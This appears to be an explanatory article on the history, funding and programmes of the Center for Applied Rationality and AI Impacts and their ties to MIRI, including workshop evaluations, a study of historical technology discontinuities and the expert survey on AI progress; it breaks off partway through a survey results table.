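# CFAR and AI Impacts: a spin-off and a sponsored project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

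## How the Singularity Institute's rationality training became a separate charity, up to 2012

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning and decision-making in workshops. It started as the training work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and became a separate charity in 2012. AI Impacts is a research project that gathers evidence on when advanced AI will come and what it will do. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, and it operated legally under MIRI rather than as a separate charity.

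CFAR is a spin-off, created when MIRI moved an activity into a new legal entity with its own board and accounts. AI Impacts is fiscally sponsored, which means that it has no charitable status of its own and a charity receives money and keeps accounts for it.

| | Spin-off | Fiscal sponsorship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the money | The new charity | The sponsor, which tracks the project's share separately |
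| Who employs the staff | The new charity | Usually the sponsor |
| Who answers to the tax authority | The new charity, with its own yearly return | The sponsor, which includes the project in its return |
| Who can end the arrangement | Only the new charity's board can close it; the parent can at most withdraw its help | Either side, on the terms of their agreement |

Sponsorship agreements vary. Some sponsors only pass donations on to a group that hires its own people; the table describes the fuller kind.

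### Why an AI organisation taught reasoning

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 30 January 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, meaning one whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. By 2011 it had a broader mission, to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. It also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and a web forum on reasoning, Less Wrong. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and agreed to change its own name to reduce confusion between the two, according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).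 MIRI has since written the new name into many of its older posts.

In 2003, when the institute needed programmers, Yudkowsky told a futurist mailing list that he hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Rationality here means sound reasoning and effective action towards one's goals. According to Timelines, he wanted the book to attract those programmers. The response to his ideas was another motive. In a 2016 New York Times passage quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Jennifer Kahn wrote that Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way round this problem.

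Kahn was writing five years after the event. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) also gave a plainer reason. It called the community of people interested in rationality "a critical source of funding and talent" and said the institute needed more critical thinkers for recruiting and fundraising.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, questioned the institute's own rationality when he interviewed its staff in February 2011. He told them that people with rare insight and general rationality should be able to turn those qualities into impressive achievements, and he saw few (Karnofsky, 2011). His notes put the institute's expenses at about $500,000 a year and Salamon's salary at $36,000. She was then working with a colleague, Carl Shulman, on getting the institute's ideas into academic publications, and the rationality teaching began a few months later.

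### The two camps of 2011

The first camp ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011 in Berkeley. Salamon (2011), in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, promised a week of hands-on exercises in applying rationality to participants' lives and goals and to reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity does not survive. The programme also included karaoke and body language. She argued for a camp over a book on the grounds that people take up a new way of thinking most easily among others who are doing the same.

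The Rationality Boot Camp began within days and lasted about ten weeks. Timelines dates its start to mid-June, but *The first four days* (Faben 2011), a participant's blog, describes classes from Wednesday 8 June. In February, Jasen Murray of the institute had told Karnofsky that he expected the camp to run from the first week of June to mid-August, which fits the earlier date. Murray had been running a fellowship that brought people to live and work with the staff for a few months, at a total cost of about $15,000 a month. The Boot Camp replaced it, so the institute devoted the summer to training when it might have devoted it to research fellows.

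### The decision to move training out

In its strategic plan of August 2011, the institute proposed to spin off rationality training so that it could "focus on Friendly AI research". It would encourage a new organisation to offer instruction like that of the two camps. This proposal came first in the plan's list of organisational improvements, above audited accounts and a whistleblower policy. The institute would keep Less Wrong and go on recruiting there. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April and became executive director in November, recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent more than a hundred hours with the staff on the plan and that the board had ratified it.

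In the Less Wrong discussion of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader asked why the institute would keep the Singularity Summit if it wanted to concentrate on AI. The reader offered the slightly uncharitable guess that the training had opponents inside the institute and the Summit had none. Money is a simpler explanation, since the plan noted that the Summit was beginning to make a profit. The guess also doesn't fit well with the fact that Yudkowsky went on to help lead the new group. Sixteen months later the institute sold the Summit.

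By February 2012 the project was temporarily named Rationality Group, and Salamon and Yudkowsky were in charge. The institute wrote in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) that it would launch the group soon so that the institute itself could concentrate on AI risk. The team had changed its method since the 2011 camps and now wrote short lessons, tested them on small groups every week and revised them after feedback. One finished lesson, with a presentation and exercise booklets, covered sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. The group was also advertising for curriculum developers, and in late March it offered Less Wrong readers prizes for exercises to teach particular mental skills.

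### The minicamps of 2012

Three camps followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, two lasting three days (11–13 May and 22–24 June) and one lasting eight (21–28 July). *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012) again offered hands-on exercises and quoted Michael Curzi, a participant from 2011: "if you're looking for superpowers, this is the place to start." The title no longer included existential risk, and the announcement mentioned making a better world instead of reducing that risk, as the 2011 announcement had. Salamon did not explain the change, but a charity that meant to teach people of all interests had reason to drop the phrase.

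The institute wrote in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) that the May camp "surpassed our expectations", but it was assessing its own event and gave no figures. CFAR tested the summer 2012 workshops more rigorously, with a randomised controlled trial that surveyed participants and a control group one year later. It also followed a further group of participants whom it had not randomised. CFAR described the design in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 but gave no results there. It did report using what it learned from these studies to write a new survey, which it used from autumn 2013. It also settled on a workshop length between the two it had tried, and all seven of its main workshops in 2013 lasted four days.

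The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, ran from 6 to 13 August that same summer. Institute staff developed it with Paul Christiano, later a co-founder of AI Impacts. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) linked SPARC to both the spin-off and the institute's search for young mathematicians who might help its research, so the institute expected to gain recruits from work it was about to transfer to the new charity.

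### From the Feynman Foundation to CFAR

The Center for Applied Rationality began as a corporation called the "Feynman Foundation". According to Timelines, its articles of incorporation were drawn up on 18 July 2011, while the Boot Camp was still running and a month before the strategic plan came out. The new name first appeared publicly on 8 May 2012, in the institute's April progress report. The corporation legally adopted it on 10 July 2012, between the second and third minicamps, by amending its articles.

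According to Timelines, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, approved the Feynman Foundation as a charity on 26 July 2011, the same day its articles were approved. Eight days would be remarkably quick for an exemption, and a nonprofit directory's entry for the *Center for Applied Rationality* lists an IRS ruling date of June 2012. The two dates are probably compatible, because the IRS normally backdates the exemption to the day of incorporation when a new charity applies within 27 months. A letter of June 2012 could well carry the earlier date. Recognition as a charity therefore came in June 2012, when the corporation still had its old name. CFAR gave 2011 as its year of formation in its tax return for 2013, but calls itself "Founded in 2012" in its *Official Records*.

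It is less clear who set up the Feynman Foundation. CFAR's return for 2012, which Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces field by field, lists three unpaid officers: William Ryan as president, Michael Keenan as treasurer and Divia Melwani as secretary. CFAR's founders do not name any of them as a founder. The stated purpose is research on human cognitive science, with no mention of workshops, which may be why ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* still lists the organisation under medical research. The founders may have planned the corporation from the start or taken over one that friends had already registered.

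### The four founders

In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch names four founders: Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and himself. He does not list Yudkowsky, who had led the planning with Salamon. Salamon brought her link to the institute and her experience of the 2011 camps.

Galef came from outside the Singularity Institute. She had a statistics degree from Columbia, several years of research for social scientists and an unfinished doctorate in economics, and by 2010 she was a freelance journalist with a podcast, Rationally Speaking. Late in 2011 she heard that friends of friends in Berkeley had secured funding for a nonprofit to improve human rationality. Galef writes in *My Story* that they asked her to help found it after a few meetings. She became CFAR's public voice and spoke about it at the Singularity Summit in October 2012.

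Andrew Critch, an academic, saw rationality as a scientific subject that draws on psychology, neuroscience, mathematics, statistics and game theory. He did not join the staff. In an earlier version of *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, he wrote that he had "helped form" the organisation and was one of its volunteers, while the other three ran it full-time. Smith's role in these years is the least clear. In 2013 he was chief financial officer, kept the books and signed the tax return, and he later taught at CFAR.

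### What the institute handed over

By December 2012 the institute was describing the separation as part of a larger change in its priorities. In MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), it wrote that it had mostly built a movement for twelve years, and that it now had enough supporters to spend much more of its money on research. It called CFAR "now-separate" but counted CFAR's launch and its five workshops of 2012 among its own accomplishments. The workshops included SPARC and a course for entrepreneurs; the other three were presumably the minicamps.

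The institute and CFAR would now raise money separately. The institute sought up to $230,000 for research, half of it from a matching fund, and told readers that CFAR would soon hold its own fundraiser. Most of the Summit's proceeds went into a fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers.

CFAR's first tax return suggests that the institute's help came mainly in kind. The corporation opened 2012 with $250, so the funding that Galef had heard about was not yet in its account. During the year it took in $70,493 in contributions and $20,000 in fees, and it spent $3,219, which is too little to run five workshops and develop a curriculum. CFAR kept its books on a cash basis, so unpaid bills would not show, but somebody else must have paid most of the cost. That was most likely the institute, which had reported the group's work as its own all through the spring. A large cash gift looks less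 likely, because CFAR declared that it did not need to list its major contributors, which a charity in its position may do only if nobody gave $5,000 or more. However, the form contains at least one apparent error, an entry of $377 for travel or entertainment for public officials.

Salamon is the only staff member who clearly moved from the institute to CFAR, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) calls her a former researcher. Yudkowsky stayed at the institute. In 2013 CFAR had nine employees on its own payroll. It paid Salamon, Galef and Smith $42,000 each, $6,000 more than the institute had paid Salamon in 2011. CFAR spent $644,478 that year, took in $560,681 and finished with net assets of $3,727 and a debt of $30,000.

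CFAR also told the IRS that it had no related organisation, and that no outsider could appoint its board or overrule it. It later ran courses for MIRI as a separate body. Its three voting board members were Salamon, Jesse Liptrap and Michael Blume. A Michael Blume was also one of the eight donors behind the institute's matching fund of December 2012.

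## CFAR's workshops and its joint programmes with MIRI, 2012 to 2019

After the separation, CFAR's main activity was a four-day workshop, usually for about 32 people. Early workshops had about 25 participants, and some later ones had up to 60. CFAR ran seven main workshops in 2013 and, according to Timelines, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. It also tried a cheaper day-and-a-half workshop in October 2014 and held its first European workshops, in the UK, that November. In July 2017 CFAR reported 909 alumni on its home page. Workshop revenue covered part of its budget.

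### A technique from the workshop

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR research associate Dan Keys mentions two of the techniques CFAR taught. One was to spend five minutes, timed by a clock, trying to solve an important problem after noticing it. The other was the implementation intention, which CFAR also called a trigger-action plan. This is a decision made in advance to do a specific thing when another specific thing happens.

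Suppose a student keeps meaning to back up her thesis. "Back it up more often" is a goal, but nothing in her day will remind her of it. With a trigger-action plan, she ties the goal to an event she will notice. When she puts her mug in the sink after supper, she will plug in the backup drive. The trigger has to be specific ("in the evening" is too vague) and the action small enough to do at once. She then pictures the sink and the drive together a few times, so that seeing the sink will remind her of the drive. If she finds a week later that she has been leaving the mug on her desk, she picks a different trigger instead of resolving to try harder.

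Most participants practised on problems with their own productivity. Keys cites psychologists who found that the technique helped people less if they were driven by a fear of falling short of others' high expectations.

### What had changed a year later

CFAR surveyed people who attended its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, about a week before their workshop, 135 took the second, on average 361 days later. Keys compared each person's two sets of answers and divided the average change by the spread of scores in the first survey to get an effect size, d. A d of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

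| Area | Significant improvement (d) | No significant change (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; satisfaction with life 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; belief in one's ability to solve problems 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
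| Behaviour | Emotions that help more than they hinder 0.41; rate of picking up useful techniques 0.34 | A logic puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation while working 0.24 | Efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, when about one would be expected to by chance. Most of the gains were small. Participants said they found a new technique that worked for them every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

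The study showed no sign that participants had become less prone to errors of reasoning, but it was poorly equipped to detect such a change. Keys tested for four of these errors, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that nobody would benefit from practice. This left the groups small, and on three of the tests participants showed no significant bias to begin with. The fourth test was a logic puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

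The two largest gains are among the least reliable. Keys thought the workshops taught people that it is good to plan for obstacles and to have emotions that serve one's goals. Participants could therefore have learned which answers sounded better without changing what they did. Questions about income and hours worked leave less room for flattering answers, and neither measure changed, though a year may be too short for a workshop to affect income.

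The study had no control group, so it can't show how the same people would have changed in a year without a workshop. Keys looked for indirect evidence. Most of these traits do not normally rise in people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. If participants had been improving steadily anyway, those who took the second survey after fifteen months should have improved more than those who took it after six, but they had not. This comparison does not rule out a quick recovery, since people may sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck and feel better within months whatever they do. Keys asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and the staff's answers leaned slightly towards high on average. That is weak evidence, because the staff were guessing about people they had mostly just met.

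The 61 people who never took the second survey are a smaller problem. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table. After extra reminders, 88% of participants in the last two workshops responded, and their average gain matched that of the whole sample.

Keys reports that the 2012 randomised trial also found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems. CFAR thought the trial was too small to be informative and did not write up the results at the time, a decision it later called a mistake. It had also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned, but it dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable. CFAR considered a second randomised trial too expensive because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

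### The joint programmes with MIRI

CFAR's programmes with MIRI were meant to improve what people who might work on AI believed about the world and the effect they had on it. Keys did not set out to measure either of these in participants.

CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program from 7 to 26 July 2015 to make participants better at technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It planned the course at short notice and would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. Applicants had an admissions interview and needed mathematical ability, but there were no formal prerequisites. Those invited attended free. CFAR believed it could not have run such a course a year earlier. Concern about AI had since become more respectable, so working openly for MIRI was less likely to put off the wide audience CFAR wanted.

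The course became an annual event. One later edition, the *AI Summer Fellows Program*, ran from 27 June to 14 July with 20 to 24 participants, who practised research alongside MIRI's staff. MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth edition, from 9 to 24 August 2019, as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. It combined CFAR's rationality teaching, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and the main disagreements in the field, and several days of research on open questions. A MIRI staff member interviewed the finalists once or twice by Skype. Food and lodging were free, but participants had to stay on site and keep the dates free of other commitments.

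In November 2017 CFAR also held a workshop for MIRI's researchers, which Timelines lists separately from that year's main workshops. The participants already worked at MIRI, so this was staff training rather than recruitment.

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops began in February 2018. MIRI and CFAR ran eight that year and many more in 2019. Each lasted five days and mixed rationality exercises with forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie and possible research directions. The workshops took place about every two months and leaned more towards computer science than the summer programme, which leaned towards mathematics. MIRI had its own funding for this work. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, lists a summer fellows programme and computer scientist workshops among MIRI's plans for a two-year grant of $2,652,500.

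### Did the programmes recruit staff for MIRI?

The main outside support for this claim comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended a grant of $1,035,000 to CFAR in July 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the 2015 summer programme "appears to have been successful in recruiting researchers" for MIRI. The grantmaker had seen only limited improvement at CFAR over the previous two years and named the programme as a possible exception.

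This assessment depended heavily on what people close to CFAR told Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, spoke with Salamon and other contacts in effective altruism. Someone other than the investigators wrote the published page, and CFAR's staff reviewed it before publication. The page includes no number of hires and no estimate of how many researchers MIRI would have found anyway, and it lists whether the programme led to new hires at MIRI as a question to follow up. Still, Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management and little reason to flatter it, so the programme probably did bring MIRI some researchers.

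The value of recruiting those researchers depends on the value of MIRI's research. When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that recruiting for MIRI might be quite valuable. It then evaluated MIRI, in part by reviewing five of MIRI's best recent results, and lowered its estimate substantially, though it remained very unsure. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

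In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of its influence on existential risk, covering MIRI, the Future of Life Institute (which works on AI risk) and Arbital (an online discussion platform). CFAR was writing about itself to highlight its impact, so the case studies are weak evidence of how often its programmes made a difference. In December it published an impact report. Dan Keys explained that the report covered only the CFAR measurements most relevant to alumni's effect on the world. Anna Salamon, writing while CFAR was trying to buy a venue, argued that donations to it were among the best ways to ease the shortage of people working on AI risk, because each donation paid for more free programmes. She said she knew of no good way to measure this.

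### The change of mission in December 2016

Until late 2016, CFAR presented itself as neutral between causes. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December that it would concentrate on AI safety. She believed that bad collective reasoning was holding back work on AI risk more than a shortage of supporters was. She therefore thought CFAR could do the most good by improving how a fairly small group of people reasoned: AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who study reasoning.

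Salamon did not want CFAR to spread its own opinions about AI. She argued that making AI safe was a research problem, and that nobody yet held opinions that would solve it if others adopted them. She also wanted a mission simple enough for the organisation to carry out, and compared the change to the one Muehlhauser had made at the Singularity Institute. Ordinary workshops would continue, partly because CFAR still needed the revenue.

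The announcement partly described what CFAR was already doing. It had run the summer programme for MIRI in 2015 and 2016, and Open Philanthropy had noted its particular interest in bringing people into work on AI risk.

Some readers objected that the new mission would drive away people who valued CFAR's distance from MIRI. In the discussion of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a participant who had enjoyed CFAR's May workshop wrote that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". The participant also wrote that the two shared staff and office space. Another reader proposed leaving CFAR as it was and creating a new organisation to improve reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. CFAR's own separation from MIRI in 2012 had followed similar reasoning.

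On 12 December, Salamon (2016) replied in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* to people who shared her concern about AI but thought that a neutral CFAR would attract a wider range of participants. She promised that CFAR would still give students all the information they would want, including information that might lead them to conclusions its staff considered wrong. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any view and use no method that would work less well if students knew about it. But it would not serve every use of rationality equally, because Salamon thought CFAR was too small to do so without spreading its efforts too thin.

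A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 camps gave the fullest argument for neutrality in response to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised mostly with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to develop and teach only methods of reasoning that supported that worry. They would also miss whatever people with other interests might discover. The lawyer added that progress on AI risk is hard to measure, so CFAR would struggle to tell whether its techniques worked, whereas someone working on global warming can check the temperature. The lawyer welcomed seminars for AI researchers and objected only to making them the whole mission.

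One reader answered that a shared commitment has value beyond the number of seminars. People can plan together more easily when each knows the others are dedicated to the same cause, and a publicly neutral CFAR could not assure them of that. This benefit is real, but it depends on excluding or converting undecided people, whom the lawyer wanted to keep.

Salamon's promises deal with how CFAR would treat its students. They do less to answer the lawyer's worry about which techniques it would develop, since an instructor can be open with students and still have learned only from like-minded colleagues. Her strongest answer to that worry was in her first post, which promised that, if funding allowed, some workshops would fill gaps in the art of rationality, not all of them chosen for their use to AI safety. Measurement remained a problem, as CFAR's studies had already had trouble detecting better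 reasoning of any kind.

The change was awkward for two of the founders, Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" with them, which she put down to poor planning and not to deliberate deception. At the end of 2016 Galef stepped down as president and Salamon took her place. It is unclear whether the new mission prompted Galef to step down. Galef had started a project under CFAR's auspices to help people in effective altruism talk through disagreements with outsiders, and Salamon specified that it would have no opinions on AI. A few days after the second post, in a discussion started by *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016), Salamon suggested a different wording: "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She conceded that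 she had not yet found a clear way to put it.

### Grants and troubles up to 2019

CFAR had very small reserves when Open Philanthropy first assessed it, because its fundraiser in the winter of 2015 had gone badly. Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected, but hoped that money would help to fix them. It set aside $720,000 of the 2016 grant for organisational improvements such as higher salaries, an operations hire and outside accountants. In return, CFAR was to publish measures of its impact and improve its financial reports. According to Open Philanthropy, CFAR largely met its organisational milestones. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018 with $1 million over two years, this time planning to judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programmes improved people's careers.

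Between May 2016 and January 2018, Open Philanthropy granted CFAR about $3.2 million, including about $1.3 million for student summer programmes. The first of these grants, $304,000, went to SPARC, the high-school camp. CFAR, itself a spin-off of MIRI, was SPARC's fiscal sponsor, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*. In May 2019, CFAR announced that its European summer programme would move to a separate organisation.

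A badly handled complaint interrupted this recovery. In September 2018 CFAR dissolved a volunteer council that dealt with disputes among its alumni, because the council had made poor decisions about allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, CFAR's executive director, apologised and accepted that CFAR had given the council too little support and oversight. CFAR then decided not to hold a fundraiser in 2018. The previous one had raised $759,829. By April 2019 CFAR was short of money, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism, gave it $150,000 to get through the next few months without major cuts. A private donor gave another $150,000 in August, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $260,000 in two grants that year.

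On 15 November 2019, four masked people protested at a California camp where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. According to Timelines, the protest followed months of accusations against CFAR's leaders. Police arrested the four, and the reunion resumed the next day. In December, Pete Michaud, a former executive director, publicly defended Salamon against accusations that he called untrue. CFAR opened a fundraiser that month and had raised $225,552 by mid-January, above its target of $200,000 but less than a third of what it had raised two years earlier.

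## AI Impacts as a project inside MIRI, from 2014

Katja Grace, a part-time researcher at MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a frequent collaborator, started AI Impacts in 2014. They wanted to gather the evidence on questions such as when AI would match human abilities and how suddenly that would happen. Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, gave two premises for the project. The first was that the details of AI's arrival matter, because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The second was that existing data can improve people's guesses about those details.

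The founders split large questions into smaller ones that evidence could answer. For example, when AI will match people at everything depends partly on when computers will be as powerful as a human brain, and a researcher can estimate the brain's power and compare it with a supercomputer's. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), a grant summary, the project had already made a preliminary estimate of this kind. Each small question had its own page, similar to an encyclopedia article, which the founders intended to revise as new evidence and objections came in.

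### One grant, step by step

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000, meant to last two years, "via" MIRI. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reproduces the announcement. As the sponsor, MIRI was the legal recipient and would have had to report the money.

AI Impacts appears to have decided how to spend the grant. Open Philanthropy gave it for general support, not for a particular study, and the announcement described AI Impacts' plans for the money, not MIRI's. AI Impacts also reviewed the announcement before publication. However, a sponsor normally keeps the legal right to refuse an expense that does not serve its charitable purpose, so AI Impacts' control over the money depended partly on MIRI's consent.

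### From a part-time researcher to a million dollars

AI Impacts started with very little money. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced two grants that together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The main grants with known dates and amounts are these:

| Date | Funder | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 |
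| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 over two years |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 for a survey |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 over two years |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $341,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave a total of about $1.5 million, nearly nine-tenths of it in 2022 and 2023. Before then, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more. EA Forum's *AI Impacts* puts the fund's contributions up to July 2022 at more than $450,000 and Open Philanthropy's at just over $180,000.

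Open Philanthropy mentioned MIRI when it announced the 2018 and 2020 grants but not in its short announcements of 2022 and 2023. The sponsorship had not necessarily ended by then. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* lists MIRI as the receiving charity for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grant, which combined $162,000 and $179,000 from the Future of Life Institute and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

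### Did MIRI influence the research?

MIRI helped AI Impacts at the beginning. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) reports that MIRI had received a donation specifically for the site, moved the pages to a better platform and worked with the founders to improve the content. Later that year Grace analysed a dataset of AI predictions that MIRI had collected. She had written a report for MIRI in 2013 on how fast algorithms improve. MIRI therefore supplied some of the project's early material and probably influenced which questions it studied first.

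There is much less evidence that MIRI influenced the answers. AI Impacts could have shared MIRI's interests without taking instructions from it, and it raised most of its money from other organisations. Its best-known result is that the typical AI researcher puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at about 5%, far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has expressed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace said that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that beliefs at AI Impacts were more varied than people thought, though this is her own account.

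### Sudden jumps in past technologies

One early AI Impacts study examined how often technologies had leapt ahead suddenly. This mattered a great deal to MIRI because Yudkowsky had long argued that AI might improve very suddenly. If technologies often leap ahead, people may get little warning before AI does. Several people worked on the study between 2015 and 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). Grace (2020) reported the results for 37 trends (38 in her summary) in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

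The researchers measured a jump in years of earlier progress. They took a record, such as the height of the tallest building, fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to its past values, and worked out how many years ahead of that curve each new record was. If the record had been rising by one metre a year and a new building was 150 metres taller than the line predicted for that date, the building was a discontinuity of 150 years. Grace counted anything of ten years or more as a discontinuity and anything above a hundred as a large one. She called a discontinuity "robust" if she judged that it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A jump in a short or erratic series would usually fail this test.

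Ten events passed it with more than a hundred years of progress:

| Event | Measure | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | From about 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours |
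| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Much faster again |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | Far outside the earlier pattern |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to the same mass of TNT | From about 2 to about 4,500 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | From about 1 mile to 25 miles |
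| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | From about 30 K to over 90 K |

Grace found another five robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and 48 events that departed from trends too unclear for her to be confident. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because people had suggested many of the trends because they expected to find jumps there. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

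Gradual improvement could also produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were already much faster than ships, so the record jumped. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far at all. Grace thought somebody watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

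Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, produced no jump on the measures Grace checked. Deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly before penicillin came into wide use. AI's performance at chess improved smoothly, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system that became famous for its success in a 2012 contest, was only a few years ahead of trend. Grace acknowledged that two AI trends are too few to show much about AI. Her more useful finding for forecasters may be that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

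The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve used for the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing along a line or an exponential curve. But naval ships, which the researchers used for comparison, had been growing along an even steeper curve, which reduces the lead to between 11 and 13 years. Grace expected further checking to change many details but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events. She concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view but doesn't make a sudden jump in AI the most likely course.

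### The expert survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is AI Impacts' best-known work. Grace has led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first round produced *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report its results.

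Grace invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for the first two rounds of the survey, and from six conferences and journals in 2023. Her team sent the 2023 invitation to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. A pilot had shown that more people answered if they were paid, so the team offered everyone $50 or a donation to charity.

Some respondents were asked when machines would be able, without help, to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". Others were asked when machines would be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls "full automation of labor". Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

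Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
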